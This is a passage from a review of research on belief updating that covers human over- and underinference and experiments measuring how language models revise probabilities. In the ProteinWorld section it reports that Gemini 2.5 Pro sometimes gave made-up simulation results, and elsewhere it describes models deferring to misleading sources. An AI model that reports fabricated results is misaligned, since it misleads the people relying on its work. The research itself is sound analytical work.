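**Cognitive reflection.** Participants in Study 1a answered three questions from a test on which people tend to do badly if they answer without thinking. The slope was about −0.18 for those who got all three right and −0.48 for those who got all three wrong, so even the most reflective participants showed the pattern.

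In Study 1b, participants said how sure they were that the best answer lay within one percentage point of their own. Less certain participants had steeper slopes, but the estimate (−0.54, standard error 0.29) was not quite statistically significant at the 5% level.

All four results are in the direction the theory predicts, but they are weaker evidence for noise than they appear. A person who answers 64% after every card shows no randomness, yet the implied weight is very high for weak cards and low for strong ones, so this person would have a highly variable weight and a steep slope. Augenblick and colleagues calculate variability from a participant's other questions, which avoids using an answer to predict itself but doesn't solve this problem. The remaining measures could reflect effort or the use of a crude rule. Someone who improves with practice may have found a better method of calculation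 or become more precise with the old one.

The asymmetric decks of Study 1a allow a comparison that doesn't depend on differences between people. Only one deck had nearly equal numbers of spades and diamonds, which made the calculation harder than with symmetric decks, and β fell from 0.76 to 0.56. On the fitted curves, the weight on a signal of strength 0.1 rises from 1.5 to 2.3, and the weight on one of strength 3 falls from 0.68 to 0.52. Greater difficulty therefore moved the weights further from 1 in both directions. The misperceived-strength account predicts this, while shrinkage toward 50% and a fixed verbal habit do not, though more people might fall back on a habit on harder problems.

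In *Huge If True*, Graeber, Roth and colleagues (2026) asked 896 American adults with trading accounts to forecast how a company's stock price would react to its earnings. Each announcement included a randomly chosen surprise, the gap between reported earnings and analysts' forecasts, worth between 0.01% and 1% of the stock price in either direction. About half of the participants, chosen at random, got a harder version in which they also had to read irrelevant company history and answer within 40 seconds. This made forecasts about a quarter more sensitive to small surprises, but about a quarter less sensitive over the whole range.

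That is good causal evidence that harder processing can strengthen reactions to small news while weakening reactions to large news. Its support for the misperceived-strength account is less clear. Because the announcements were hypothetical, there was no correct forecast for each surprise, so a steep response to small news can't be classified as overinference. Graeber and colleagues also propose a different process, in which investors don't know how much a dollar of surprising earnings should change a firm's value and learn about this from the size of the surprise. An enormous surprise would imply an implausible jump in value, so they conclude that earnings are a poor guide to value and discount the news.

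On this view the pattern need not be a mistake. Graeber and colleagues examined 224,350 real announcements and found that prices of firms that are hard to value respond more steeply to small surprises and less steeply to large ones. If investors had overreacted, prices should later have reversed the strong initial reactions. They found no sign of this, but their estimate is too imprecise to exclude a full reversal. This argument doesn't apply to the card task, because the contents of the decks completely determine how strong the card is as evidence.

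### Betting and option prices

In real markets, nobody knows the correct probability or everything the traders know. Augenblick and colleagues therefore used a test that needs only the beliefs themselves. It compares how much beliefs move with how much uncertainty they remove. For a belief p that an event will happen,

movement = (new p − old p)²

uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

For someone who follows Bayes' rule, movement must equal the reduction in uncertainty on average, whatever process generates the news. A little algebra shows why. For any single revision,

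movement − reduction in uncertainty = (1 − 2 × old p) × (new p − old p)

If the old belief is 80%, the first factor is −0.6, so the difference is positive if the belief falls back toward 50% and negative if it rises further. A Bayesian can't expect her belief to move in either direction on average, because if she expected to believe 85% tomorrow, she would already believe 85% today. Her expected revision is therefore zero, and so is the expected difference. People who overreact tend to reverse part of their revisions later, which makes their average movement too large, while people who underreact keep revising in the same direction, which makes it too small.

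Suppose a person in the card task answers 55% after the weak card, when the correct answer is 52.5%, and then learns the deck's color. Uncertainty falls from 0.25 to zero, so expected movement over the two steps should be 0.25. It is 0.2525, which is slightly too much. If the person instead answers 88.4% after the strong card, when the correct answer is 95.3%, expected movement is about 0.197, which is too little.

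Augenblick and colleagues used the time left before the outcome to separate weak news from strong news. News in the opening minutes of a game, or months before an option expires, usually reveals little about the outcome. In a million simulated games, observers who followed the researchers' model changed their estimates too much early and too little late. Observers with a constant error either overreacted throughout or underreacted throughout.

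The betting data came from Betfair, an exchange where people bet against each other, and covered more than 5 million transactions in about 260,000 sporting events from 2006 to 2014. Odds of 3 to 1, for example, imply a 25% chance of winning. In soccer, basketball, baseball, ice hockey and American football, movement exceeded uncertainty reduction early in games and fell below it later. In basketball, the switch came around the end of the third quarter, about when it did for the fans in Study 2.

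Options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, pay out according to the value of the index on a fixed date. Their prices therefore imply probabilities for different ranges of that value. Augenblick and colleagues used options with 955 expiration dates between 1996 and 2018, and followed each for its last 100 trading days. Far from expiration, the implied probabilities moved back and forth while uncertainty barely fell. About ten trading days before expiration, uncertainty began to fall faster than the probabilities moved.

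They then regressed average movement on average uncertainty reduction. Bayes' rule predicts an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1.

| Market | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Soccer | 0.0009 | 0.92 |
| Basketball | 0.0018 | 0.81 |
| Baseball | 0.0026 | 0.89 |
| Ice hockey | 0.0018 | 0.95 |
| American football | 0.0015 | 0.91 |
| S&P 500 options | 0.0065 | 0.68 |
| S&P 500 options, adjusted for risk aversion | 0.0060 | 0.73 |

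An intercept of 0.0018 corresponds to a probability rising by three percentage points and then falling by three, with nothing learned. Every intercept and slope differs from the Bayesian value in the predicted direction, and the differences are statistically significant.

Market data are still weaker evidence than the experiments. A price can differ from what any individual trader believes, and speculative trading can make it react more than those beliefs do. Base-rate neglect and random noise in prices also produce excess movement. A price that jumps for no reason tends to come back, and this noise would be most visible when there is little real news. Augenblick and colleagues repeated the options analysis with a measure corrected for noise and found much the same pattern. Trying dozens of assumptions about risk aversion also hardly changed the results. The best reason to take the market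 results seriously is that they match experiments in which the strength of the signal was known or could be estimated.

### More possibilities and different questions

In all three of Augenblick and colleagues' experiments, participants judged which of two things was true. Ba and colleagues found the usual underreaction with two equally likely bags of colored balls, but overreaction with three, and the overreaction grew steadily as the number of bags rose to eleven. In these more complex problems, people still overreacted less to precise signals than to noisy ones, but the range an experimenter tests may not include a point where they switch from overreaction to underreaction.

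Ba and colleagues also found that people underreact to news that fits an unequal prior and overreact to news that contradicts it, even with two bags. They attribute this to surprising news drawing attention to the less likely possibility. Base-rate neglect would produce the same asymmetry. Suppose the prior is 80%, and a person gives it half its proper weight but weighs the signal correctly. After a confirming signal with a precision of 70%, this person answers 82% instead of 90%, which is an underreaction. After a contradicting signal of the same precision, the person answers 46% instead of 63%, which is an overreaction.

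*The inference-forecast gap in belief updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2026) reports a result that is harder for any theory about signal strength to explain. Participants learned about a firm that was either good or bad. Monthly growth in its stock price averaged 100 if the firm was good and 0 if it was bad, with random variation. After seeing one month's growth, participants estimated the probability that the firm was good and, in a different part of the experiment, forecast the next month's growth. The two answers should be the same number, so someone who thinks there is a 70% chance that the firm is good should forecast growth of 70.

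In a working-paper version of their study, Fan and colleagues report that 61% of answers underreacted to the evidence and 24% overreacted when the question was about the firm. When it was about future growth, 40% underreacted and 54% overreacted. Showing participants their own probabilities while they forecast had little effect on this gap, and most participants could convert a probability into an expected value when that was all they had to do.

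Since both questions followed the same signal, a single misperception of its strength can't explain the difference. Fan and colleagues trace most of it to shortcuts. When judging the firm, people left their answer at the prior 30% of the time. When forecasting, they did so 22% of the time, but another 20% of forecasts were exactly 100 after good news or 0 after bad, as if the signal had removed all doubt. A further 12% repeated the growth figure they had just seen. An average weight below 1 can therefore arise because some people ignored the signal while others used it well.

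Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues (2023) also challenge the idea that people's answers vary smoothly around the truth. In well-known statistical puzzles, they find that answers cluster around several distinct values, and that changing an irrelevant detail shifts the clusters. They attribute this to selective attention, with people using the statistic that stands out and neglecting the rest. Augenblick and colleagues found smoother distributions in their own experiments, where large, irregular decks gave people few convenient numbers to rely on, and almost everyone revised in the right direction. Their model may describe such judgments better than it describes answers to problems with one or two salient figures.

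Bastianello and Imas propose a way to reconcile the inference-forecast gap with misperceived strength. They suggest that different questions remind people of different past experiences, which pull their estimates toward different values. When asked which situation came to mind, participants associated inference with coin flips and forecasting with company profits. High persistence makes a month's profit weaker evidence about the type of firm but stronger evidence about future profits. In both inference and forecasting, people overreacted to the weaker signals and underreacted to the stronger ones.

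Two further experiments tested this explanation. In one, Bastianello and Imas drew attention to persistence by adding comprehension questions and asking people to recall a lasting and a temporary process from their own lives. Participants then responded more to differences in persistence and less to the size of the shock, as one would expect if attention is limited. In the other, they described the same quantity, the firm's average long-run profit, in two ways. People asked about the firm's average profits behaved as if persistence were normally 0.1, while those asked to forecast its long-run profits behaved as if it were 0.9. The value toward which people shrink their estimates can therefore depend on the wording of the question as well as on the evidence.

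## Language models on numerical tasks with a known correct answer

Researchers do not appear to have published a test of a language model on the card task of Augenblick and colleagues across its full range of signal strengths. Nobody seems to have shown models single signals with precisions between 0.5 and 0.6, where the theory predicts the most overinference, and plotted how much weight the models gave the signal. Researchers have tested models on tasks with a reference answer, involving urns, coins, poker hands and invented proteins. Most of these tasks combine many signals or measure only the size of the error, so they can't show whether overinference turns into underinference as signals get stronger.

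### The missing card test

The missing test would tell a model what two decks contain, show it one card drawn from one of them, and ask for the probability that the card came from the green deck. It would use the sixteen evidence strengths of Study 1a, from 0.02 to 3.00, with many different decks at each strength. A good share of the questions should use strengths below 0.41, which correspond to precisions below 0.6.

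Many decks are necessary because, when the signal is weak, small errors in a model's answers cause large errors in the estimated weight it puts on the signal. If its answers at a strength of 0.1 vary by five percentage points, the estimated weight varies by about 2. Averaging over 100 decks with independent errors would reduce the standard error to about 0.2, enough to distinguish a weight of 1.5 from a weight of 1. The model should also answer to at least one decimal place, since the correct answer after the weakest card is 50.5%.

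With symmetric decks, a model can get the right answer without comparing the decks, a problem that may matter more for models than for people. A green deck with 177 spades and 160 diamonds is 52.5% spades, and 52.5% is also the correct probability of green after a spade, so a model can simply divide 177 by 337. Asymmetric decks make this shortcut detectable because it gives the wrong answer. Suppose the green deck has 200 spades among its 337 cards and the purple deck has 160. After a spade, the correct probability of green is 200/360, or 55.6%, but the green deck is 59.3% spades. A model that used the shortcut would answer 59.3%, which corresponds to a weight of 1.7 on the signal, but the error would not come from an imprecise sense of the signal's strength.

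Half of the questions should ask about green and half about purple, in separate conversations, because a model whose answer about green is in the same conversation may subtract it from 100 to answer about purple. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for the probabilities of related future events and checked whether the answers obeyed basic rules, such as adding up to 100%. When each question had its own conversation, the model broke the rule in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions shared a conversation, violations fell to 10% of scenarios for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in thirty for Gemma 4 31B.

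Each question needs three versions, in which the model immediately gives a number, writes out its reasoning first, or can use a calculator. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are best for testing immediate answers because researchers can confirm that no hidden reasoning came first. The prompt shouldn't tell the model to act as a participant in an experiment, since it might then imitate human biases described in its training data. New deck sizes and a new cover story would make it harder for the model to recall the published results.

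If a model misperceives the strength of evidence, its immediate answers should have larger errors when the numbers are awkward, and writing out the calculation should remove most of the errors. A stock answer of "about 75%" would not depend on the numbers. A weight of 1 at every strength would be harder to interpret, because the model might have done the division without writing it out. There would then be no noisy estimate for the theory to explain, and the experimenter would have to try harder decks.

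### Urns and poker hands

Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025), in *Who is More Bayesian*, gave several versions of ChatGPT a task much like the card task. Two bingo cages hold different, known mixtures of balls, and a random device, such as a die, picks one of the cages. The subject sees a sample of balls from that cage (six in one of the experiments) and says which cage they more likely came from. In other versions of the task, subjects state a probability.

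Mu and colleagues compared the models with people from earlier experiments. They measured decision efficiency, which is the subject's expected chance of picking the right cage divided by the best achievable chance. People scored above 96%. GPT-3.5 was 12.1% less efficient than people in one experiment and 21.9% less efficient in a harder one. GPT-4 was about as efficient as people, GPT-4o was 1% and 3.5% more efficient, respectively, and o1, an early reasoning model, came close to 100%.

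In their written answers, GPT-3.5 often left out the prior, GPT-4 generally used Bayes' rule but made algebra mistakes, and GPT-4o usually got the algebra right too. These models are all long out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

Decision efficiency is a poor measure of how well someone judges the strength of evidence. If both cages are equally likely at the start, a subject who can tell which cage the sample favors will always pick the more likely one and score 100%, however badly they misjudge the sample's strength. Unequal priors make the measure slightly more informative. Suppose the prior for cage A is one in three and the sample favors A with a strength of 0.9. The correct probability of A is then 55%, but a subject who gives the sample a weight of 0.7 thinks it is 48% and picks B. That mistake reduces the chance of winning only from 55% to 45%, and it happens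 only when the sample and the prior nearly cancel. A model could therefore have near-perfect efficiency and still overinfer from weak signals and underinfer from strong ones.

A poker experiment comes closer to measuring the response to evidence strength. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain collected 1,084 beliefs from Llama 3.1 70B in a two-player game and compared them with two probabilities, one based only on the cards and a Bayesian one that also used the opponent's actions. The model's revisions were nearly the same size whatever the evidence, and three to six times too large. It gave "trash" hands a probability of 17%, when the reference figure was 66%.

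Augenblick and colleagues' theory predicts that an observer with no idea how strong a signal is will make revisions of a fixed size. However, Ilanyan and Jain report an overall inflation, which isn't enough to tell whether the model underinferred from the strongest signals.

It is also unclear whether the model's revisions usually went in the right direction. Their correlation with the correct revisions was only about 0.06. If the correct revisions were normally distributed around zero, revisions of a fixed size that always went in the right direction would have a correlation of about 0.8 with them. Either the 0.06 figure compares only the sizes of the revisions, or the model often revised in the wrong direction, in which case the theory's prediction of a switching point doesn't apply.

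### Coin flips

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each model saw 100 flips of a coin whose chance of heads was 25%, 50% or 75%, and predicted the next flip after each one. The researchers took the token probability of "heads", averaged over both orders of the answer options, as the model's belief and compared it with the correct value under Bayes' rule.

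The models' estimates usually moved in the right direction. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often went too far toward 0% or 100%. The smaller models also gave noticeably different answers depending on whether the flips arrived one at a time in a conversation or all together in one prompt. This difference was smaller in larger models.

The larger models may have overshot because they more faithfully followed the instruction to predict, rather than because they overinferred. After 75 heads in 100 flips, the right prediction is "heads", so the probability of that token can be close to 1, as it can in a choice between two decks, even though the chance of heads is only about 75%. Asking for a percentage would distinguish between the two explanations.

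Even with a better question, this experiment would mostly measure how a model responds as evidence accumulates. It could show that a model is too cautious or too extreme after 100 flips, but it couldn't show the signal strength at which overinference switches to underinference, because it doesn't test single signals of different strengths.

Samanta and colleagues also gave the models 50 film ratings from an unknown user, who belonged to one of four types. The models had to infer the type and predict the user's rating of another film. Larger models identified the type better, but their predictions didn't reliably improve. This resembles the gap Fan and colleagues found between people's inferences and their forecasts. The comparison is complicated because the models received only each type's average rating for each film, while the Bayesian reference used the full distribution of ratings, so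 some shortfall from the reference was inevitable.

### Consistency with a model's own probabilities

An experimenter who can't supply the likelihoods can still check whether a model's revisions agree with likelihoods taken from the model itself. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) did this with short pieces of text in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*. In one example, they compared the model's probabilities that a speaker's favorite author is Jane Austen or William Shakespeare before and after the speaker mentions a preference for "social observers". The expected revision is the log of the likelihood ratio, computed from the probability the model assigns to the remark after each author's name. The observed revision is the change in the log-odds of the two names.

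The Bayesian coherence coefficient is the correlation between expected and observed revisions. Across ten models from five families, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.74 and was generally higher for larger models. The correlation doesn't measure whether revisions are the right size, since halving every revision would leave it unchanged. The slope of observed on expected revisions is more useful for that. It should be 1, but it ranged from 0.30 to 0.48.

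The models seem to have revised less than their own likelihoods implied. Part of this shortfall could be a statistical artifact, because noise in the expected revisions flattens the slope. Dividing the slope by the correlation gives the ratio of the observed revisions' spread to the expected revisions' spread, and this ratio is still only 0.50 to 0.74.

This looks like conservatism, but a single slope for each model can't show a switching point. The models also moved in the expected direction only 64% to 76% of the time, and uncertainty about direction generally leads to underinference at every strength. Imran and colleagues also found that the slope was lower when the evidence was improbable text. This is relevant to Noor and Yang's theory, in which a clue's rarity can affect the response to it, but long or awkwardly worded evidence is also improbable. None of the models had more than 15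 billion parameters or any training beyond text prediction.

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways for a model to take in evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian revisions, and others seemed to follow a learned heuristic. The researchers measured the deviation from a Bayesian update, which they call the "information processing gap". This gap is a distance, so it can show that a revision is wrong but not whether it is too large or too small.

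The heuristics often led to better performance on later tasks than exact Bayesian calculation did. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' own probabilities describe the world badly. If so, consistency with them is a doubtful goal. When a model's likelihoods make a clue seem twice as strong as it is, a revision consistent with those likelihoods gives the clue twice the correct weight, and a heuristic that halves that weight corrects the error. Pulling a noisy estimate toward a typical value can improve accuracy in the same way, so the bias that Augenblick and colleagues describe may be a sensible response to imprecision.

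### How many observations a belief is worth

In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li and colleagues measured the amount of evidence that a model acts as if it had. They described a coin in one of two ways, either as a record of every toss in order or as a summary of the numbers of heads and tails. Then they added sixteen new tosses, of which 25% or 75% were heads, and asked for an estimate. Across many such cases they fitted

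new estimate = c + a × (old share of heads) + b × (new share of heads)

Here a is the remaining influence of the old evidence, and b is the influence of the new evidence. With m new tosses, the old belief carries as much weight as m × a/b observations.

For a Bayesian observer who starts with every bias equally likely, a = n/(n + m + 2) and b = m/(n + m + 2), so the formula gives n, the true number of old tosses. With 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a is 0.78 and b is 0.20. When the three largest open models were asked for the probability of the next toss, a was between 0.50 and 0.65 and b was between 0.32 and 0.38. For these models, the formula gives 21 to 32 old tosses instead of 64.

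Response-scale compression doesn't affect this measure. If a model squeezes all its estimates toward 50%, a and b shrink by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. But the experiment can't locate a switching point, because it varies the amount of evidence rather than the strength of a single signal.

Li and colleagues tested nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, which answered without written reasoning. They asked two questions with the same correct answer: how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses, and the percentage chance that the next toss is heads. The table shows how much weight each model gave to 64 observations, expressed as a number of observations, so every figure should be 64.

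| Model | Record, next 100 tosses | Summary, next 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25 | 65 | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen3 8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46 | 52 | 21 | 13 |
| Qwen3 32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | unreadable | unreadable | 24 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3 235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
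| Qwen3.5 397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The models treated the records as worth 20 to 53 observations and the summaries as worth 9 to 151. The figure of 25 for Llama is unreliable because its estimate hardly depended on the record. Larger models came no closer to 64. When the question was about the next toss, the largest models treated records and summaries alike but undervalued both.

A simpler comparison confirms that the form of the evidence matters. Li and colleagues took records and summaries of 64 tosses that had led models to almost the same estimate for the next toss, then added the same 16 tosses to each. In four of the six smaller models, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a record. In Qwen3.8 27B it moved 2.5 times as far after a record, and in Qwen3 32B there was no difference.

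Even the layout of new evidence had a large effect. In three of the models, Li and colleagues also read the token probabilities for the next toss after a record of 64 tosses. The correct influence (b) of 16 new tosses was 0.20. The measured influence was 0.36, 0.71 and 0.76 when the new tosses were on a separate line, and 0.00, 0.08 and 0.18 when they continued the existing line. An experimenter who used only one layout could have concluded that models overreact to new evidence or that they ignore it, depending on the layout.

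Some results resemble the human pattern, but with the amount of evidence in place of signal strength. When asked about the next 100 tosses, Qwen3 8B treated a record of 8 tosses as if it were 17 and a record of 64 as if it were about 40, so it overweighted the small record and underweighted the large one. But when asked about the next toss, it treated 8 tosses as if they were only 6. Qwen3.8 27B, asked about the next 100 tosses, treated 8 tosses as if they were 2 and 64 as if they were about 40, so it underweighted both records. One fixed expectation about the amount of evidence can't produce all these figures, but a different expectation for each question might, as Bastianello and Imas propose for people.

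Li and colleagues suggest instead that the models keep no count of the evidence and re-estimate their answer from the text each time. In one test, they blocked the later part of Llama's computation from attending to the first 48 tosses in a record of 64. The record's influence on the prediction fell to 34% of what it had been, and the number of observations it was worth fell to 29%. Llama had processed the last 16 tosses while it could still attend to the first 48, but that wasn't enough to preserve the effect of those earlier tosses.

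### Written reasoning and tools

When three of these models could reason in writing before answering the next-toss question, their errors nearly disappeared. Without reasoning, they had weighted 64 observations as if there were 17 to 30 when given a record, and 16 to 107 when given a summary. With reasoning, they weighted them as if there were 58 to 67 in either form. In almost every reasoning text, the model wrote down the old and new counts, added them and computed a proportion.

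The remaining mistakes came mostly from counting. With a summary of 64 tosses, 94% to 99% of answers were correct, compared with 64% to 79% with a record, which the model had to count itself. In 183 cases, Qwen3.8 27B's miscount led to a different answer from the true count, and its final answer followed the miscount in 179 of them. So the model did not shift its result toward 50% or a favorite number when stating it. Answering from a record of 64 tosses also took a median of between 1,900 and 11,100 tokens, depending on the model, more than twice as many as answering from a summary.

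Filbry and colleagues found a similar improvement on a harder problem. In their ProteinWorld task, a model must identify which of eight classes an invented protein belongs to. It receives the prior and, for each of six possible experiments, the exact probability distribution of results under each class. It chooses an experiment, receives the result, and states a new probability for every class. An ideal Bayesian agent does the same task for comparison.

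In the easier version, a formula gives the correct answer. Five models without reasoning soon moved far from it and ended up giving the true class a probability more than 30 percentage points below the ideal agent's. The newer models often picked the most likely protein correctly but gave it too much or too little probability. This fits the misperceived-strength account, which describes knowing which way to revise a belief but not by how much.

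Filbry and colleagues did not report whether the errors depended on the strength of the evidence. They measured errors using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which describes how far one probability distribution is from another. If the correct probability is 80%, answers of 67% and 90% both have a divergence of about 0.04, although the first is too cautious and the second too extreme. Researchers could use the same task to test for a switching point by sorting the revisions by the strength of each experimental result.

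Reasoning brought the divergence close to zero for all three models that supported it. Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal agent throughout. The models applied Bayes' rule correctly, and their few remaining errors were in arithmetic. They often used thousands of tokens to recheck an answer that was already right.

In the harder version, no formula gives the answer, so it is usually approximated by simulating many random cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this method but could not run a simulation. It sometimes reported made-up simulation results and sometimes used approximations that were too crude. Once it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal agent.

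Besides improving arithmetic, written reasoning can make language models accumulate evidence more like people. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) found this effect by fitting a model of systematic departures from optimal behavior to both people and language models, although the two still differed in how they gathered evidence. The fitted model includes people's departures from Bayes' rule, so a language model can become more like people without following the rule more closely. A language model that reasons in words without calculating the likelihoods might therefore take on human errors instead of losing its own.

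### What is left when a model can calculate

On the card task, calculating the signal strength gives an exact value instead of a noisy estimate, so the misperceived-strength account predicts no bias. Given the results on coins and proteins, a current model with written reasoning or a calculator would probably have a weight close to 1 at every strength.

Written reasoning may not be necessary in the newest models. Li and colleagues tested GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon with reasoning switched off, and Claude Opus 5.5, whose reasoning can't be switched off, at its lowest setting. GPT-6 Sol gave a record of 64 tosses the weight of 67 to 72 observations, Gemini 58 to 59 and Claude 66. For summaries of the same tosses, the weights were 39 to 49, 59 to 64 and 66, respectively. Only GPT-6 Sol still showed a marked difference between the two forms.

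Qwen3 235B, given the same prompt format, valued records at 16 to 18 observations and summaries at 44 to 103, so the format doesn't explain these good results. But outsiders can't tell what computation precedes a proprietary model's reply. Claude used reasoning tokens on 98% of the prompts, with a median of 156, and Gemini used some on 5% even with reasoning switched off. These models may judge the amount of evidence better, or they may simply calculate before they answer.

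Calculation helps much less when the problem doesn't supply the likelihoods. In another of Li and colleagues' tests, a source with a stated record of accuracy reported the coin's chance of heads, and then sixteen new tosses followed. Applying Bayes' rule here requires an assumption about what the source would say when mistaken. With reasoning switched on, the models used different rules. Qwen3.8 27B used only the tosses in 54% of cases. Qwen3 32B most often worked out the probability that the source was right, in 46% of cases. Qwen3.5 122B averaged the report and the tosses according to the source's accuracy in 47% of cases and used only the tosses in 43%. These rules weight the evidence differently, so the answers would differ even if the arithmetic were perfect.

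## Language models given evidence in words, advice or laboratory data

Most evidence comes without likelihoods. A model that reads an anonymous post, an adviser's opinion or the result of a drug screen can usually identify which conclusion the evidence favors, but it must also estimate how strongly, often with no way to calculate the answer. Augenblick and colleagues' theory describes this situation. Written reasoning nearly eliminated models' errors with coins because it replaced an estimate with an exact figure, which may not be possible with this kind of evidence.

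Experimenters need a standard for how much a model should revise its belief before they can say it revised too much. Some tell the model how accurate a source is, which determines how much weight its advice should get. Others compare forecasts with known results, or check whether a model's beliefs are consistent over time. Several have no standard, and can show only that a model revises its belief more for one piece of evidence than for another.

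### Strong and weak evidence in words

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, used language models to write strong and weak passages for the same science questions, all containing the correct answer. The strong and weak passages differed in source (an authoritative one or an anonymous post), detail, recency, or type of evidence (a controlled experiment or a witness's observation). GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o then answered the questions.

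Stated confidence (p = 0.015) and confidence measured by repeated sampling (p = 0.038) were both higher after the strong passages. Token probabilities, which can be close to 1 whatever the underlying belief, didn't rise consistently. Higher stated confidence didn't always come with better answers, since accuracy was lower after passages from authoritative sources, and after detailed passages, than after their weaker counterparts.

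The comparison has only two levels of strength and no correct size for the response, so it shows only that stated confidence moves in the right direction. In another test, Kim and colleagues paired each question with a passage written for a different question, so the correct response was no change in confidence. GPT-4o's stated confidence on the science questions fell from 92.5% to 86.1%, while its accuracy fell only from 73% to 70%. This isn't overinference in the theory's sense, since an irrelevant passage favors no answer, but it shows that stated confidence can respond to text that carries no evidence.

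### Advice from a source of stated accuracy

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city. They then gave it invented advice, attributed to another language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, that agreed or disagreed with its answer. On a two-way question, advice from a source with accuracy r has a strength of ln(r/(1−r)), so they could calculate how an ideal observer would respond. They measured confidence from token probabilities instead of asking for a percentage.

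When the prompt hid Gemma's first answer, opposing advice changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as it would have changed an ideal observer's, and supporting advice 1.095 times as much. The ratios for opposing and supporting advice were 3.40 and 1.26 for Gemma 3 27B, and 2.44 and 1.08 for GPT-4o.

These ratios compare percentage points, which exaggerates the asymmetry. Suppose a model is 80% confident and receives advice that is 80% accurate. An ideal observer's confidence would rise to 94% if the advice agreed and fall to 50% if it disagreed. Because confidence can't exceed 100%, the ratio can't exceed 1.42 for supporting advice in this example, but it can reach 2.67 for opposing advice. In log-odds, from the same starting point, Gemma 3 12B's ratios correspond to weights of about 1.2 for supporting advice and 3.6 for opposing advice, so a large asymmetry remains.

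The misperceived-strength account doesn't predict that asymmetry. Advice that is 80% accurate has a strength of 1.39 whether it agrees or disagrees with the model. An observer with a noisy estimate of that strength would pull it toward the same expected strength in both cases, so the belief would move equally far in log-odds in either direction.

Base-rate neglect, which can produce the same asymmetry in people, fits Gemma's results better. In the example, an observer who ignored the earlier belief and gave the advice 2.4 times its correct weight would have ratios of 2.55 and 1.17, close to Gemma's. But base-rate neglect can't fully explain the results, because Gemma changed its answer less often when it had been more confident.

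The ratios pool every level of accuracy, so they can't show a switching point. Kumaran and colleagues' data on changed answers come closer to showing one. An ideal observer abandons an answer when the opposing adviser's accuracy exceeds the observer's confidence in that answer. The table compares that rule with the confidence at which Gemma 3 12B changed its answer half the time, and converts the result into the apparent strength of the advice.

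| Adviser's accuracy | Ideal threshold | Gemma's threshold | True S | Implied S | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% | 0 | 1.2 | undefined |
| 60% | 60% | 92% | 0.41 | 2.4 | 6.0 |
| 70% | 70% | 96% | 0.85 | 3.2 | 3.8 |

The weight falls as the advice gets stronger, as the theory predicts, but it is still far above 1 when the adviser is 70% accurate. Gemma nearly always switched with more accurate advisers, so its threshold could not be measured.

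The first row is harder to attribute to a noisy sense of strength. The prompt described 50% as random chance, yet the advice had the same effect as a signal with a strength of 1.2. Deference, a tendency to go along with any suggestion, is a simpler explanation. Kumaran and colleagues doubt that deference is enough, partly because a deferential model should overweight agreement as well as disagreement. The ceiling on confidence weakens but doesn't defeat that argument.

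They also found the opposite tendency, to stick with an earlier answer. When the prompt showed Gemma its first answer, its confidence in that answer rose by about 21 percentage points, and it changed its answer in 13.1% of cases, compared with 32.5% when the answer was hidden. The effect vanished when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model. Earlier answers normally stay visible in a conversation, so a model tested in one may underinfer from opposing evidence because of this tendency, regardless of how strong the evidence seems.

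### Deference as an imitation of misperceived strength

Deference can produce exactly the curve that Augenblick and colleagues predict. Suppose a model always moves toward a suggested answer by a fixed amount d, and adds a fraction w of the evidence's true strength:

shift in log-odds = d + w × S

In the simplest version of their theory, the average shift is (1 − α) × S₀ + α × S. If d equals (1 − α) × S₀ and w equals α, the two formulas are identical.

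The explanations predict different responses to a source that is less accurate than chance. Such a source's suggestion is evidence against the answer it names. An observer who only misjudges the strength of evidence should therefore move away from that answer, while one who defers to the source may still move toward it.

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, ran this test on four-option questions with two small models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B. They described a predictor that was right with probability r and otherwise picked one of the three wrong answers at random. Bayes' rule then requires a shift of

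ln(3r / (1 − r))

which is zero at 25%, the level of a random guess, and negative below that. They used nine accuracies from 0% to 100%.

Both models moved toward the suggested answer even when the predictor's stated accuracy was 25% or zero. Raising the accuracy from 5% to 95% should have increased the shift by 5.89, but it increased by only 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. A suggestion from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still produced a shift of about 0.44 toward the answer, compared with at least 2 for a suggestion from the user's dog. The models did move away from an option when a professor explicitly said it was *not* the answer, with shifts of −3.1 and −1.5.

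These results suggest that the models defer to the source rather than misperceive the strength of its evidence, though the models may also have failed to work out that a source worse than chance is evidence against what it suggests. Either way, the models don't reliably perceive the direction of the evidence, so one of the theory's conditions isn't met.

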